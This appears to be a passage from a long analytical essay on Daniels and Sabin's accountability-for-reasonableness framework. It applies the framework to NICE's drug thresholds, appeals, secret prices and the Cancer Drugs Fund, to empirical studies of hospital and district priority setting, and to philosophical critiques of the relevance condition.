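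But Daniels and Sabin also set a standard for the content of the reasons, and the change does less well on that standard. NICE said that the new thresholds "aim to support the life sciences sector and broader economy". The relevance condition requires reasons about meeting a population's varied health needs from limited resources. A patient who waits longer for an operation because the money went to a new drug might not accept the prosperity of drug companies as a reason. A defender could reply that a stronger industry eventually produces better drugs and more tax revenue, but nobody can weigh that argument without an estimate of how much this would improve health, and when. Committees may not reason this way themselves, since Charlton notes that NICE's methods came to exclude a treatment's effect on economic productivity.

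NICE expects the higher range to add three to five medicines a year to the roughly 70 it already recommends, which are 91 percent of those it evaluates. *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reports an estimate that the drug industry's trade body made from early data. Both figures count only the people who gain. NICE is not reopening past rejections merely because the range has moved, so two drugs with the same ICER can now get different decisions depending on when their appraisals ended.

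### What the health service gives up

If the health budget is fixed, the £40,000 for each lung patient has to come from other care. In 2015, the health economist Karl Claxton and colleagues published the best-known estimate of what that care would have achieved. They compared parts of England that spent different amounts on each type of disease to estimate how much health an extra pound had produced. *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* reports their result as £12,936 per QALY for the financial year 2007/8.

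At that price, £40,000 spent elsewhere would have produced about 3.1 QALYs. The lung drug produces 1.5, so treating one patient with it loses about 1.6 QALYs overall. For the drug to break even, the care it displaces would have to cost about £26,700 per QALY, more than twice Claxton's figure. Nobody can identify the patients who lose QALYs when the drug is funded. They might see a nurse less often or wait longer for a scan, and they won't know that a lung drug was the cause.

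Economists have several reasons to doubt this estimate's precision. Areas often spend more because their residents are sicker, so the researchers needed statistical methods to separate the effect of spending on health from the effect of health on spending, and those methods rest on assumptions that nobody can fully check. They had good data on deaths but much less on quality of life, so they had to infer effects on quality of life from effects on deaths. The result is also an average. Patients will lose less health than it suggests if a hospital pays for a drug by cutting its least useful service, and may lose more if the hospital cuts whatever is easiest. Prices have also risen since 2007/8, so the estimate would be higher in today's money.

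*The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* focuses on structural uncertainty, its term for uncertainty about how to build the calculation. It notes that one core group of authors produced the main estimates and changed its approach over a decade. An earlier version of Claxton's work gave £18,317 for the same year. Later studies by members of the group, covering 2003/4 to 2012/13, gave ranges of £5,000 to £15,000 and £5,000 to £10,000.

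This spread is a good reason not to treat £12,936 as exact, but it does little to support NICE's range. Even at £18,317 per QALY, the £40,000 would have bought about 2.2 QALYs elsewhere, and at £5,000 it would have bought 8. *Caveat emptor NICE* likewise puts the true figure at about £13,000 "but probably lower". Inflation and the difficulty of measuring quality of life could narrow the gap between these estimates and NICE's range. If they don't close it, the range leads the health service to buy drugs that provide less health than other patients lose, and the 2026 increase makes this worse. Buying such a drug could still be defensible for a very severe disease, provided NICE says openly that it is accepting the loss. Philosophers also dispute whether anyone should add up QALYs across people at all.

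### Appeals and the Eisai case

Appellants have 15 days to appeal after NICE issues the final draft guidance, according to its *Technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies appeals*. They may argue that NICE acted unfairly, that it exceeded its powers, or that the recommendation is unreasonable in the light of the evidence submitted. They can't win just by showing that a different committee might sensibly have decided otherwise. Outside the appeal process, a company can ask for a fresh appraisal if it has new evidence significant enough to change the result.

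The regulations, in the part headed *The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence*, give the right to appeal to "a person aggrieved" by a recommendation, but NICE's *Who can lodge an appeal and on what grounds?* restricts it to consultees, the organisations and experts with a formal role in the appraisal. Consultees include the company, national patient groups, professional bodies and the health authorities that pay for care. A patient who needs the drug but has no formal role has to persuade a consultee to appeal. Patients whose care the drug displaces have no group of their own and depend on the health authorities to object for them.

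*When The Outcome of An Appraisal Is Not Nice*, a review of 75 NICE appeal decisions, found that manufacturers brought 47 percent of appeals, while patient groups and professional groups brought 22 percent each. Appellants succeeded on at least one ground in 44 percent of cases. They complained most often that NICE had misjudged the evidence, but complaints of unfairness were the most likely to succeed. This success rate suggests that the appeal panel is willing to find against NICE, though the figures don't show how often a successful appeal changed which treatments patients could get.

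The most important challenge went beyond NICE's own panel to the courts. NICE had restricted donepezil, an Alzheimer's drug sold by Eisai, to patients whose disease had reached a moderate stage. It gave the organisations it consulted a version of the economic model that they could read but not run, so Eisai could see the assumptions and results but could not check whether the drug still looked like poor value when an assumption changed. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that withholding the working version was unfair because it denied Eisai a proper chance to test the reasoning behind the restriction. The court did not decide whether the restriction itself was right.

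The ruling shows that the publicity condition can require more than published reasons. NICE had published its reasons, but people could not challenge a calculated conclusion unless they could repeat the calculation. NICE now offers the working model to organisations taking part in an appraisal. They must keep it confidential, use it only to test whether it is reliable, and delete it once the final guidance is published. These terms protect the company's intellectual property, but the wider public still has to rely on the participating organisations to check the model.

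### Secret prices

Drug companies often offer the health service a discount on condition that the discounted price stays secret, because other countries would ask for the same terms. The ICER depends on the price, so anyone with the ICER and the other figures could calculate the discount. In many appraisals NICE therefore withholds the exact ICER and says only whether it is above or below the acceptable level.

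The committee and the academic group see the real prices. The patients and clinicians who attend as experts see most of the confidential material, but not the secret discounts on the other drugs in the comparison. A rival company doesn't see those discounts either, so its model has to let NICE's academics enter any discount from 0 to 100 percent. Under the manual, companies can't black out a study's methods or any clinical data that is already public, but the owner of confidential data has the final say on its release.

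This arrangement gets the health service lower prices, and patients benefit from the savings. But it limits the kind of comparison that Daniels hoped publicity would allow. A patient refused one drug can read why NICE accepted another, but can't tell whether the second was better value if both ICERs are secret. In 2018, for instance, NICE recommended pertuzumab for advanced breast cancer without publishing the ICER behind the decision. The committee disclosed only that, even on the company's own estimate, the drug had no chance of being cost-effective at £30,000 per QALY. Readers could see that NICE had made an exception, but not how large it was.

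### The Cancer Drugs Fund

Pertuzumab had reached patients before NICE approved it because politicians had created a way to bypass NICE. In 2008 NICE rejected several drugs for late-stage cancer, and after a public outcry it introduced a rule that gave extra weight to treatments that extend the lives of people close to death. This raised the effective limit for these treatments to £50,000 per QALY. In 2010 the government went further and began using a separate Cancer Drugs Fund to pay for cancer drugs that NICE had rejected or not yet appraised.

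The evidence for many cancer drugs is weak. Charlton notes that their trials often run for a short time, lack a comparison group, or rely on substitutes for survival, such as how long patients live before the disease gets worse. Drug companies often pay for the trials. One interviewee in the study spoke of "huge uncertainty" about the drugs that NICE typically assessed under its end-of-life rule.

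Under accountability for reasonableness, the fund's problem was that it singled out one disease. A person dying of heart failure could ask why an equally short and uncertain extension of life counted for more if the patient had cancer, and there was no justification for the fund that the heart patient had reason to accept. Charlton cites population surveys and the deliberations of NICE's panel of citizens as signs that fair-minded people might not support some of the values behind these special rules.

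In 2016 NICE's committees took over deciding which drugs the Cancer Drugs Fund would cover. A committee could now recommend a drug for the fund if it had "plausible potential" to meet the criteria for routine use, while researchers gathered more evidence. This brought the fund's decisions back under a process with published reasons and appeals. But Charlton argues that the change also reversed the burden of proof, because a committee had to show that a drug lacked this potential before rejecting it outright.

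The fund also made later refusals harder. By 2018 pertuzumab had been available through it for several years, and the committee said it had to be mindful of withdrawing what patients and clinicians now regarded as standard treatment. It treated the drug as meeting the rule for people near death, although these patients typically lived longer than the rule's limit of 24 months. The trial results were unusually good, so the committee may have reached the right answer, but its reasoning gave weight to the access patients already had because the fund had bypassed NICE. In 2022 NICE replaced the rule for people near death with severity weights, which apply to medicines for any disease.

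### How far NICE has moved from its own standard

Charlton's 2019 study is the fullest account of how NICE has changed. It compared 32 policy documents from 1999 to 2018 and drew on interviews with eight people who had long taken part in NICE's work or observed it closely. Charlton found that NICE's basic method had stayed the same, but that fixed rules had gradually replaced the committees' judgement and NICE had become more willing to approve drugs on weak evidence.

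Rules help committees treat similar drugs alike, and they let companies know in advance what they must show. Charlton accepts this, especially for the technical work of estimating an ICER, but objects to using rules to settle moral questions without giving reasons. Under the rule for people near death, a drug that added three months counted the same as one that added five years. One interviewee described some committee decisions as a "rubber stamping exercise". Several interviewees suggested that the £50,000 limit came from a political need to approve a particular drug whose ICER was close to that figure. If they were right, the published reason was not the real one, and NICE breached both the publicity and the relevance conditions.

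The documents are good evidence that NICE's written policy changed. The evidence about motives is much weaker because it rests on what a few insiders recalled. Charlton also didn't measure how many poor-value drugs NICE approved as a result, though the interviewees consistently believed that NICE was now recommending drugs it would have refused 15 years earlier.

In January 2020 NICE replaced its 2008 statement of values with a new set of principles that no longer mentions accountability for reasonableness. Charlton found in a 2021 study that the share of the text dealing with procedure rose from 15 percent in the old document to 45 percent in the new one. Yet the new principles tell readers less about the grounds for NICE's decisions. They leave out the rule for people near death, the lower discount rate for some long-lasting benefits, and the top of the cost-effectiveness range. A determined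 reader could find most of the rules in the technical manuals, which is enough for a drug company with specialist staff but of little use to most patients.

Charlton and DiStefano (2024) later found that the problem goes beyond poor explanation. In *An empirical ethics study of the coherence of NICE technology appraisal policy*, they checked whether the moral commitments in 20 policy documents in force at the end of 2021 fitted together. Most did, around values such as fairness, reasonableness and legitimacy. The conflicts were over how NICE specified cost-effectiveness, which groups it favoured, how much uncertainty it thought reasonable, and whether it valued innovation for its own sake. NICE has since rewritten its manual, so some of these conflicts may no longer exist.

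The public's role in settling such questions has shrunk. In 2002 NICE set up a Citizens Council, a representative sample of the public, because it accepted that its committees had "no particular legitimacy" to determine the social values of the people the health service serves. The council met once or twice a year to discuss questions such as how much severity should matter, and NICE drew on its conclusions in its statements of values. Charlton reported in 2019 that the council had not met since 2015. It therefore had no say in the £100,000 threshold that NICE adopted in 2017 for drugs for very rare diseases. NICE adopted that threshold although its principles at the time were that committees should evaluate such drugs in the same way as any other treatment.

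## What happened when hospitals and health authorities were tested against the four conditions?

Most organisations that ration health care are hospitals and local health authorities with far fewer resources than NICE, and researchers who compared them with Daniels and Sabin's conditions found that most fell short. In *Setting healthcare priorities in hospitals*, Barasa, Molyneux and colleagues (2014) reviewed 24 studies of how hospitals divide their budgets and choose new drugs and equipment. About half of the studies used accountability for reasonableness (13 in one part of the review, 12 in another). According to the review, all of these found that hospitals did not meet the relevance condition. Only 4 of 12 found a formal way to appeal. In the other eight, dissatisfied staff went directly to the chief executive.

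These findings show whether organisations comply with the conditions. They don't show whether trying to comply changes an organisation's decisions, or whether it makes the people who lose out more willing to accept the result. The literature often conflates these questions, although the amount of evidence on each differs. Two reviews alone include about two dozen studies of compliance, but only a handful of studies bear on changed decisions and almost none on acceptance.

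### How many organisations comply

*Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level* (Waithaka, Tsofa and colleagues, 2018) is a similar review covering the regional and district bodies between a national ministry and the local clinics. It found 16 evaluations, 12 of which used accountability for reasonableness. For *What do hospital decision-makers in Ontario, Canada, have to say* (2005), Reeleder, Martin and colleagues sent a questionnaire in January 2001 to the chief executives of all 160 hospitals in the province, asking them to rate their own hospital on each condition from 1 to 5. They received 86 replies and counted a 4 or a 5 as a good rating.

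| Condition | Hospital studies (Barasa and colleagues) | Regional and district studies (Waithaka and colleagues) | Ontario chief executives giving a good rating (Reeleder and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | met in none | met in 3 of 12 | 75.0% |
| Publicity | generally unmet, no count given | met in 1 of 12 | 56.0% |
| Appeals | formal mechanism in 4 of 12 | met in 1 of 12 | 56.6% |
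| Enforcement | some mechanism in 4 | met in 0 of 12 | 39.5% |

The chief executives rated their own hospitals much more favourably than researchers rated the organisations they studied. Nobody checked the chief executives' answers against minutes or asked their staff. One respondent wrote that "our appeals process is informal, but open to access including the Board", which an outside evaluator would probably have marked as a failure. The gap is a reason to be cautious about any organisation's assessment of its own process, including a frontier lab's. Even with self-assessment, only 60.7 percent of the chief executives called their priority setting fair overall, and those at larger hospitals tended to give lower ratings.

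The survey also casts some doubt on the claim that every hospital study found the relevance condition unmet. It appears to be one of the studies that Barasa and colleagues reviewed, and three quarters of its respondents gave relevance a good rating.

Researchers also tended to read the relevance condition strictly. They usually considered who had taken part as well as the organisation's reasons, and marked the organisation down if it had left out the public or front-line staff. In the review by Waithaka and colleagues, 10 of 13 studies found that the organisation had used evidence, but only 3 of 12 found the relevance condition met, mainly because few organisations had involved the community. The framework may not require public participation at all, so a hospital could decide for good reasons and still fail the condition when it is read this way. The publicity results are harder to excuse,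 because organisations commonly announced decisions without giving reasons.

The evidence is also less varied than the number of studies suggests. Half of the 16 regional and district evaluations come from three African districts, all sites of one research project. Douglas Martin of the University of Toronto co-wrote the Ontario survey and several of the best-known case studies. The case studies rely on interviews, and the researchers judged for themselves whether each condition was met.

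### Waiting lists, hospital budgets and intensive care beds

In 2004 Canada's federal and provincial governments agreed to shorten waits in five areas: cancer, heart procedures, joint replacement, sight restoration and diagnostic scans. Ontario put C$222.5 million into its part of the plan, appointed panels of clinicians, managers and researchers to advise on it, and published each panel's report online within ten working days. For *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* (2007), Bruni, Laupacis and colleagues read 25 documents and interviewed 28 people to find out how the decisions were made.

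Bruni and colleagues found that the public could read what the panels recommended but not how or why the decisions were made. From the interviews, they identified eight considerations, including a hospital's spare capacity, equity between regions and the chance of quick results. Nobody had formally adopted these as criteria, and panel members weighted them differently. They concluded that the strategy partly met three of the conditions and failed the appeals condition.

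The choice of the five areas had even less justification. One interviewee said they "came off the top of somebody's head", and others thought politicians had picked them to please ageing baby-boomers. People inside the programme also disagreed about whether it took resources from other care. One said that operating rooms were being cancelled 17 to 20 times a month because other surgery could not get the staff, who were needed to meet the targets. Another said that billing data showed no effect on other services. A formal appeals process would have let surgeons and patients outside the five areas require an answer.

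No member of the public sat on a panel, and most interviewees did not see this as a shortcoming. They said the work was too technical, patients would argue from their own experience, people did not want to be involved, and there was no time (one panel had about five weeks).

In *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, Kapiriri and Martin (2006) studied a 1,500-bed national referral hospital in Uganda, where they interviewed 70 planners, doctors and nurses. The hospital had asked the government for 60 billion shillings and received 25 billion. It had a formula for dividing the money, based on each department's beds, emergencies and patients. The children's department received almost 40 percent of the emergencies, but its doctors said surgical departments did better because their heads knew how to lobby and "make noise".

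Some people who had gained from lobbying defended it as fair because anyone could approach the director. But lobbying made a department's share depend partly on how persuasive its head was, which has nothing to do with how sick its patients are. Kapiriri and Martin wanted appeals in which staff give reasons and managers respond with their own, including when they refuse.

Even in a well-funded hospital, staff may not follow a clear rule when time is short. Cooper, Joglekar and colleagues (2005), in *Communication of bed allocation decisions in a critical care unit*, interviewed 18 people about an 18-bed unit in Toronto that was usually full. Hospital policy gave the critical care physician sole authority over the beds, but surgeons and trauma doctors often arranged a bed with the nurse in charge, and the physician might not know about the decision or the reason for it. Families could be left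 out entirely. Cooper and colleagues thought these "parallel tracks" might be unavoidable in an emergency, and recommended guidelines on who must speak to whom.

### Why the same failures recur

Decision-makers rely more on informal reasons when they have poor information. Barasa and colleagues found that a lack of information was the obstacle studies reported most often. Without reliable figures on need, a department head has little evidence to counter a more forceful colleague. Outside money also distorts priorities. According to Waithaka and colleagues, the Malindi district in Kenya included a tetanus campaign in its annual plan because donors wanted to pay for it, even though the district did not consider it a priority. Better data would solve only part of the problem, since Ontario had plenty of experts and still started from five areas that nobody could properly justify.

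Often only insiders know the reasons for a decision, because nobody has written them down, as in Ontario. Managers may also be afraid to publish them. Some at the Ugandan hospital feared that the public would misunderstand technical information and demand more, while others expected people to stop blaming managers once they knew how little money there was. Planners in Tanzania did not know how much money the ministry would send, and did not want to announce plans that they might be unable to pay for.

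Staff appeal to the chief executive, because that person can reallocate money. Doctors at the Ugandan hospital found the management committee too busy to deal with one department's complaint, so they wrote to the director. A formal appeal can achieve little once the whole budget is committed, and people stop complaining after they have seen several complaints fail. Barasa and colleagues reported that in Chile, which has a history of military rule, a government culture that discouraged disagreement also hindered appeals.

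Daniels and Sabin did not specify who should carry out enforcement, and researchers applying the framework often turned this condition into one about leadership. For example, *What do District Health Planners in Tanzania think about improving priority setting* (Mshana, Shemilu and colleagues, 2007) makes local leaders responsible for ensuring that the other three conditions are met. This is convenient because every organisation already has leaders, but it leaves decision-makers to police themselves, and the process may not survive a change of staff. NICE, by contrast, answers to regulations and courts that stay in place when its managers leave.

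### Whether trying to comply changes decisions

The most ambitious attempt to introduce the framework took place in the districts of Mbarali in Tanzania, Malindi in Kenya and Kapiri Mposhi in Zambia. It began in 2005, when Mshana and colleagues held six workshops in Tanzania with health planners, officials and community representatives. Most participants welcomed the idea, and a pharmacist said it was the first time anyone had invited him to discuss a health issue. A senior nurse was more wary, and asked how planners could explain to a community why its priority had been left out while an influential person went around making promises.

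The project started in 2006 with European Union funding. In each district, researchers and local health managers formed a team that described how decisions were made, compared this with the four conditions and tried to close the gaps. The districts received no extra money for health care.

*Implementing accountability for reasonableness framework at district level in Tanzania* (Maluka, Kamuzora and colleagues, 2011) followed the early results in Mbarali. Managers translated the district's health priorities into Swahili and pinned them up in the hospital, clinics and village offices. The lists gave each activity, such as ten days of training in emergency dental care for three clinicians, and its cost, but not why it had been chosen over something else. Managers asked for comments and received none, which they put down to people not knowing their rights. But hospital staff said they were afraid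 to comment in writing because their bosses might recognise their handwriting. A member of the board that was supposed to approve the district's plans said the board had never received them.

Byskov, Marchal and colleagues (2014), in *The accountability for reasonableness approach to guide priority setting in health systems*, reported the final results from all three districts, based largely on project records and 54 interviews. Some decisions changed. Mbarali's managers visited twelve villages and added some of the villagers' concerns to the district plan. The plan also finally included a washing machine that hospital staff had repeatedly requested. When an outside organisation abruptly ended its HIV treatment programme in Kapiri Mposhi, the district's managers persuaded others to share the work. They also published criteria for hiring the workers who spray insecticide against malaria, and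 reported that the teams then performed better.

Malindi changed very little. The district had three transfers of its chief medical officer, and unrest after the 2007 election disrupted the work further. Managers did not systematically communicate the reasons for their decisions in any of the three districts. Appeals became more common in Kapiri Mposhi, but in Mbarali only one of ten facilities that displayed their priorities received any appeals from the community.

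It is hard to know how much of this to credit to the framework. The project had no comparison districts, and researchers who had helped to introduce the framework also evaluated it. Byskov and colleagues accepted that they could not attribute changes in services to the framework. A provincial official said Kapiri Mposhi already had good leaders and the project had "just supplemented the efforts". Managers' stated intentions were also a poor guide to what they did. Mbarali's managers planned early on to bring women, young people and people with HIV into planning meetings, but the records show these groups were not invited. The managers said they lacked the authority to invite them and the money to pay them for attending. Community representatives did take part in planning for 2011/12.

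Some of the change may have lasted. *Has stakeholder participation in health facility governing committees promoted social accountability?* reports that Mbarali did well in a 2018 national survey of how accountable health facilities were to their communities. But the survey was not designed to test the project, and other things may explain the rating.

Moving money seems to be harder than changing procedures. Waithaka and colleagues found four studies that checked whether a health authority had shifted resources between services, and only one found that it had. These authorities had generally used a budgeting method designed to shift resources, but they often lacked the evidence to defend a cut, or the people running the exercise were too junior to impose one. An organisation could therefore publish better reasons and hear more appeals without changing its budget much.

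### Whether people who lose accept the outcome

Daniels and Sabin began with a patient who has been refused treatment, but the researchers in these studies rarely questioned such patients. The respondents to the Ontario survey were chief executives. The researchers who studied the Ugandan hospital and the Toronto intensive care unit interviewed no patients. The African project was meant to improve trust in health services, but Byskov and colleagues concluded that it was too short to show whether it did.

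The closest evidence on acceptance comes from the recruitment of insecticide sprayers in Kapiri Mposhi. After managers opened up the process, all the applicants and their communities reportedly accepted the result. This is encouraging, but losing a job to another applicant is very different from losing a treatment. Waithaka and colleagues also list one study that found greater acceptability and one that found satisfied stakeholders. "Stakeholders" can include the managers who ran the process, so neither result establishes much about the people who lost.

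Approving of the framework is different from accepting the decisions made under it, because someone can favour publishing reasons and still reject the reason they are given. The Tanzanian planners liked the framework before anyone had used it to refuse them anything. Maluka, Kamuzora and colleagues (2010), in *Improving district level health planning and priority setting in Tanzania*, also set out to learn whether managers, officials, health workers and committee members found the framework acceptable.

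Kieslich and Littlejohns (2015), in *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, knew of no study that had tested whether organisations that did better on the four conditions were also viewed more favourably by the people affected. They published a plan to test this in clinical commissioning groups, the bodies that took over buying local health care in England in 2013. An audit would score each group from 1 to 5 on eight values, including transparency, accountability and cost-effectiveness. Interviews with patient groups, clinicians and members of the public would then show whether people thought better of the decisions made by groups with higher scores.

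Published results of that comparison are hard to find. *How reforms hamper priority-setting in health care*, a later study from London, cites the audit tool but is based on interviews with local decision-makers. Even a clear positive result would have been hard to interpret. The audit covers the content of decisions as well as the process, so it could not isolate the effect of the four conditions. A group with more money might also score well and be popular simply because it refused fewer requests.

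Kieslich and Littlejohns expected that some people would still distrust an authority that met every condition, for instance because of local political loyalties. Publishing the reasons for a decision could also make it less acceptable, if the reasons were bad. That would count in favour of the framework, since people should be able to reject bad reasons. Several participants in the discussions that led to the study thought a transparent process was worth having whatever people thought of its decisions. Daniels and Sabin's moral argument can survive on that basis, because it concerns what people have good reason to accept, whether or not they accept it. But anyone who recommends the framework as a way to calm disputes is predicting how people will behave, with very little evidence so far.

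## Can fair-minded people agree on which reasons count?

Philosophers who criticize accountability for reasonableness have mostly criticized its relevance condition, which requires decisions to rest on reasons that fair-minded people accept as relevant. Ford (2015), in *Accountability for reasonableness: the relevance, or not, of exceptionality in resource allocation*, called the other three conditions less controversial and easier to apply. Bruni and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with relevance in the field. They found that no member of the public had helped decide how to shorten Ontario's waiting lists, so nobody could know whether the public would have considered the same reasons relevant as the experts did.

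Relevance is the only one of the four conditions that restricts what an organisation may decide. A health plan could publish a terrible reason for a decision, hear appeals, and satisfy a regulator who checks that it did both. If fair-minded people can't agree on which reasons are relevant, little in the framework rules out such a reason.

### Disagreement over reasons and weights

The philosopher Alex Friedman argued in 2008 that fair-minded people often can't agree on which reasons count, and Heinrichs illustrates the argument with a patient's age. Suppose a hospital has one donor heart and two patients who need it, aged 25 and 65. If every life matters equally, age is irrelevant. If every year of life matters equally, age is relevant because the younger patient will probably live longer with the heart. Age is also relevant if everyone should get a chance at a complete life, because the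 older patient has already had most of one. Careful philosophers have defended each of these views, so fair-minded people can disagree about whether age should count at all, as well as how much.

Friedman also doubted that an agreed list of reasons would help much, because disputes over how to weigh efficiency against need can be as hard to resolve as disputes over the list.

Daniels has a good answer to disagreement about how much weight each reason deserves. He promised only that the losing side would recognise the reasons that prevailed, not that people would agree on the result. Kapiriri and Martin similarly claim only that the search for mutually justifiable terms "narrows, though does not eliminate" the controversy.

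Age is a harder case for Daniels, because a patient who loses may reject the reason itself. In *Just health*, a 2009 reply to critics, Daniels wrote that he did not expect the process to produce consensus on relevant reasons, and that organisations might therefore have to vote. In the same passage he described deliberation as a way to focus on reasons that even the losers of a vote will agree are relevant. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if a 65-year-old patient thinks age is irrelevant and the committee votes to count it, the patient has lost to the kind of reason that deliberation was meant to filter out. Daniels may have meant only that people won't agree on which decision the relevant reasons support. That reading removes the contradiction, but it doesn't settle whether age is a relevant reason.

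How much this matters depends on how many disputes resemble the one about age, and many don't. Ford lists the factors that Singer and colleagues found in their study of the cardiac and cancer committees, such as benefit, side effects, quality of evidence and cost, and notes that Daniels confirmed these were the kind of reason he meant. Daniels and Sabin also pointed to the criteria used by the Medical Advisory Panel of the American insurers Blue Cross/Blue Shield. A new technology needed regulatory approval and adequate evidence, had to improve health, had to do so at least as well as the established alternatives, and had to work outside research settings. It is hard to imagine a fair-minded person calling any of these irrelevant. But they mainly screen out treatments that don't work, and help much less when a committee has to choose between two treatments that do.

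Friedman's own solution was to stop excluding any kind of reason. A committee would hear every argument, including religious ones, and judge each by its consistency, plausibility and explanatory power, regardless of the authority it claimed. One argument for this, which Ford notes, is that people can be right even when their reasoning is misguided, so a committee that discards badly argued ideas may lose good ones. In *The ethical canary*, Charlton and DiStefano (2024) report a related complaint that refusing to consider faith-based reasons itself reflects a substantive view that nobody can justify independently.

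This remedy would improve matters by making committees answer arguments that they can now dismiss. It does less to resolve the underlying disagreement, because people of different faiths also disagree about what is plausible. It also doesn't answer Daniels's objection that people outside a faith have little reason to accept refusals based on it. A committee could reasonably hear any argument, as Friedman proposes, but justify its decision only with reasons that don't depend on a particular faith, which would address Daniels's objection.

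### Who counts as fair-minded?

Friedman's most difficult point for the framework is that people disagree about which disagreements are reasonable. Some think it plainly unreasonable to leave the sanctity of life out of a decision about treatment. Others think no reasonable person could expect them to treat anything as sacred. Each side could say the other isn't fair-minded, and the definition of fair-minded doesn't settle who is right, because both may sincerely want terms they can justify to everyone else.

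Rid found that one of Daniels's explanations of a relevant reason was circular. It defined relevant reasons as those fair-minded people can agree are relevant to caring for patients with limited resources, and fair-minded people as those who look for reasons they can accept as relevant to meeting health needs fairly. These definitions wouldn't help a committee that didn't already know which reasons were relevant.

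Others have said more about whose agreement counts. Ford cites Mark Sheehan's definition of a reasonable person as someone who understands the nature of the decision, accepts that somebody has to make it, sees that there is room for reasonable disagreement, and is disposed to reach a decision. An organisation could use this definition to choose committee members, but it is too weak to determine which reasons count, because a drug company's lobbyist could meet every part of it while arguing only for the company's product.

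John Rawls's account, on which Daniels's work builds, is stricter. As *Consent for Medical Treatment* explains it, a rational person chooses effective means to their own ends. A reasonable person is also willing to act on principles from which they and others can reason in common, and considers how their actions affect other people's well-being. The lobbyist fails this test. According to *Conscientious Objection in Health Care*, Rawls traces unreasonable disagreement to prejudice, bias, and self-interest or group interest, so a racist fails it too. The same article points out that the test still allows a lot. For example, someone who objects to abortion at every stage of pregnancy can pass it, provided the mother's life is not in danger.

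The vagueness of "fair-minded" is a fairly minor problem, which Daniels could fix by borrowing Rawls's definition. Friedman's point would still hold, since both sides of the dispute over the sanctity of life would count as reasonable under it.

Ford tested the relevance condition on a decision that local health authorities in England regularly face. They can fund a treatment they normally refuse if a patient's circumstances are exceptional. Ann Marie Rogers went to court after her local authority refused to fund the cancer drug trastuzumab. Her oncologist said that she was one of about twenty of his patients who would benefit from it, so she was not exceptional. To fund only some of those twenty, an authority would need to find a relevant difference between them and the others. Fair-minded people would readily agree that a better chance of responding to the drug is relevant. They would probably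 disagree about whether having young children is, and the authority could not use the condition to settle the matter.

Lauridsen and Lippert-Rasmussen, whom Ford counts among the condition's prominent critics, turned this kind of difficulty into an argument about legitimacy, which seems to run as follows. Many people think that political decisions are legitimate only if citizens consent to them. Citizens don't agree on any principle for sharing out health care, so legitimate rationing looks impossible. Daniels and Sabin respond by asking citizens to accept a set of conditions for deciding. But this works only if an institution can apply the conditions without taking sides in the original dispute, and Lauridsen and Lippert-Rasmussen argued that the relevance condition doesn't generally allow institutions to tell relevant reasons from irrelevant ones. A committee that has to decide whether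 age counts will then rely on its own view of justice, to which many citizens never consented. They also rejected the claim that the framework and deliberative democracy together are necessary and sufficient for setting legitimate limits.

One reply is that consent is a very demanding standard, which few laws would meet either, and that legitimacy can also come from other sources. Charlton and DiStefano trace part of it to the organisation's legal and political status, which a public body such as NICE has whether or not everyone accepts its criteria. Accepting this reply means giving up the claim that the four conditions are sufficient for legitimacy, which Daniels and Sabin's defenders should do.

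It is still plausible, as a weaker conclusion, that meeting the conditions strengthens an organisation's claim to be obeyed.

### What a fair procedure can prove

Rid's main complaint was that Daniels left it unclear how a fair process makes its outcome fair. Rawls had distinguished several ways in which it might. In perfect procedural justice, there is a right answer and the procedure always reaches it. If two people should get equal shares of a cake, for example, one can cut and let the other choose first. A cutter who wants as much cake as possible, and has a steady hand, will cut it evenly. In imperfect procedural justice, there is a right answer but the procedure can miss it. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, but even a well-run trial sometimes convicts an innocent person. In pure procedural justice, as in an honest game of roulette, there is no right answer for the procedure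 to reach.

Daniels mostly presented his framework as pure procedural justice, in which any result of a fair procedure is fair. Rid objected that a health plan could then follow every step, reach a decision that violated fair equality of opportunity, and call the result fair, which Daniels would never accept. The framework doesn't fit perfect procedural justice (dividing a cake) or imperfect procedural justice (a criminal trial) either. Both require a single right answer, and Daniels turned to procedure because his theory of justice doesn't supply one.

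On Rid's "constrained pure" reading, justice first rules out some options, and a fair process then chooses among the rest. Suppose a health plan is considering an expensive chemotherapy that gives about 60 percent of patients with no other treatment two more months of life. The plan could cover everyone who needs the drug, nobody, or only men. Covering only men would be unjust, but either of the other options is fair if a fair process selects it.

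Daniels replied that the later chapters of his book should already have made this view clear, so he and Rid agreed. But on this view, a patient whom the plan refuses can't object that the process missed the right answer, because there may not be one. The patient can object only that the decision was outside the permitted range or that the process was flawed, so the details of the process matter a lot.

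Rid thought those details needed work. For example, the plan could cover the chemotherapy from January to June, when its committee cared most about giving desperate patients a chance, and refuse it from July, when the committee cared more about total benefit. Each decision would be permissible, but the plan would treat similar patients differently for no good reason. Publicity makes this inconsistency easier to notice but doesn't forbid it, so Rid proposed explicitly requiring consistency. Rid also wanted impartial decision-makers, public involvement before the decision, and a specified voting rule.

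Daniels replied to the last point that the choice between a simple majority and a larger one is a detail that may depend on the level at which an institution operates. That seems fair about the size of the majority. But it matters more when the rule is chosen, because an organisation that already knows how its members will vote can choose the rule that produces the result it wants.

### One large loss against many small gains

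Badano objected that the relevance condition admits too much. Almost any consideration has some bearing on "value for money" in meeting health needs, so organisations end up with long lists of criteria, and total efficiency usually has a privileged place among them. Badano thought this unfair for a reason that Rawls had given against utilitarianism, which is that adding up different people's gains and losses treats them as if they were one person. Someone may accept a painful operation now to avoid worse pain later, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. When a health service imposes a loss on one patient so that others can gain, the patient who loses is not compensated in this way.

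The philosopher Iwao Hirose defended adding up people's well-being, arguing that this recognises people as separate because it counts everyone's well-being equally. Badano replied that equal counting isn't enough, because a person can also count each of their own interests equally, and those all belong to one person.

Efficiency is obviously relevant to value for money, so a committee can't solve the problem by declaring it irrelevant. Badano therefore suggested replacing the relevance condition with a stricter "full acceptability condition", which Wong later adopted for algorithms. It requires that every reasonable person be able to accept the rationale, not just recognise it as relevant. Any allocation leaves somebody worse off than they might have been, so decision-makers have to settle for the option that is least objectionable to the person who likes it least. To find that option, Badano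 follows the philosopher Thomas Nagel in comparing the people affected in pairs and asking which has the stronger objection.

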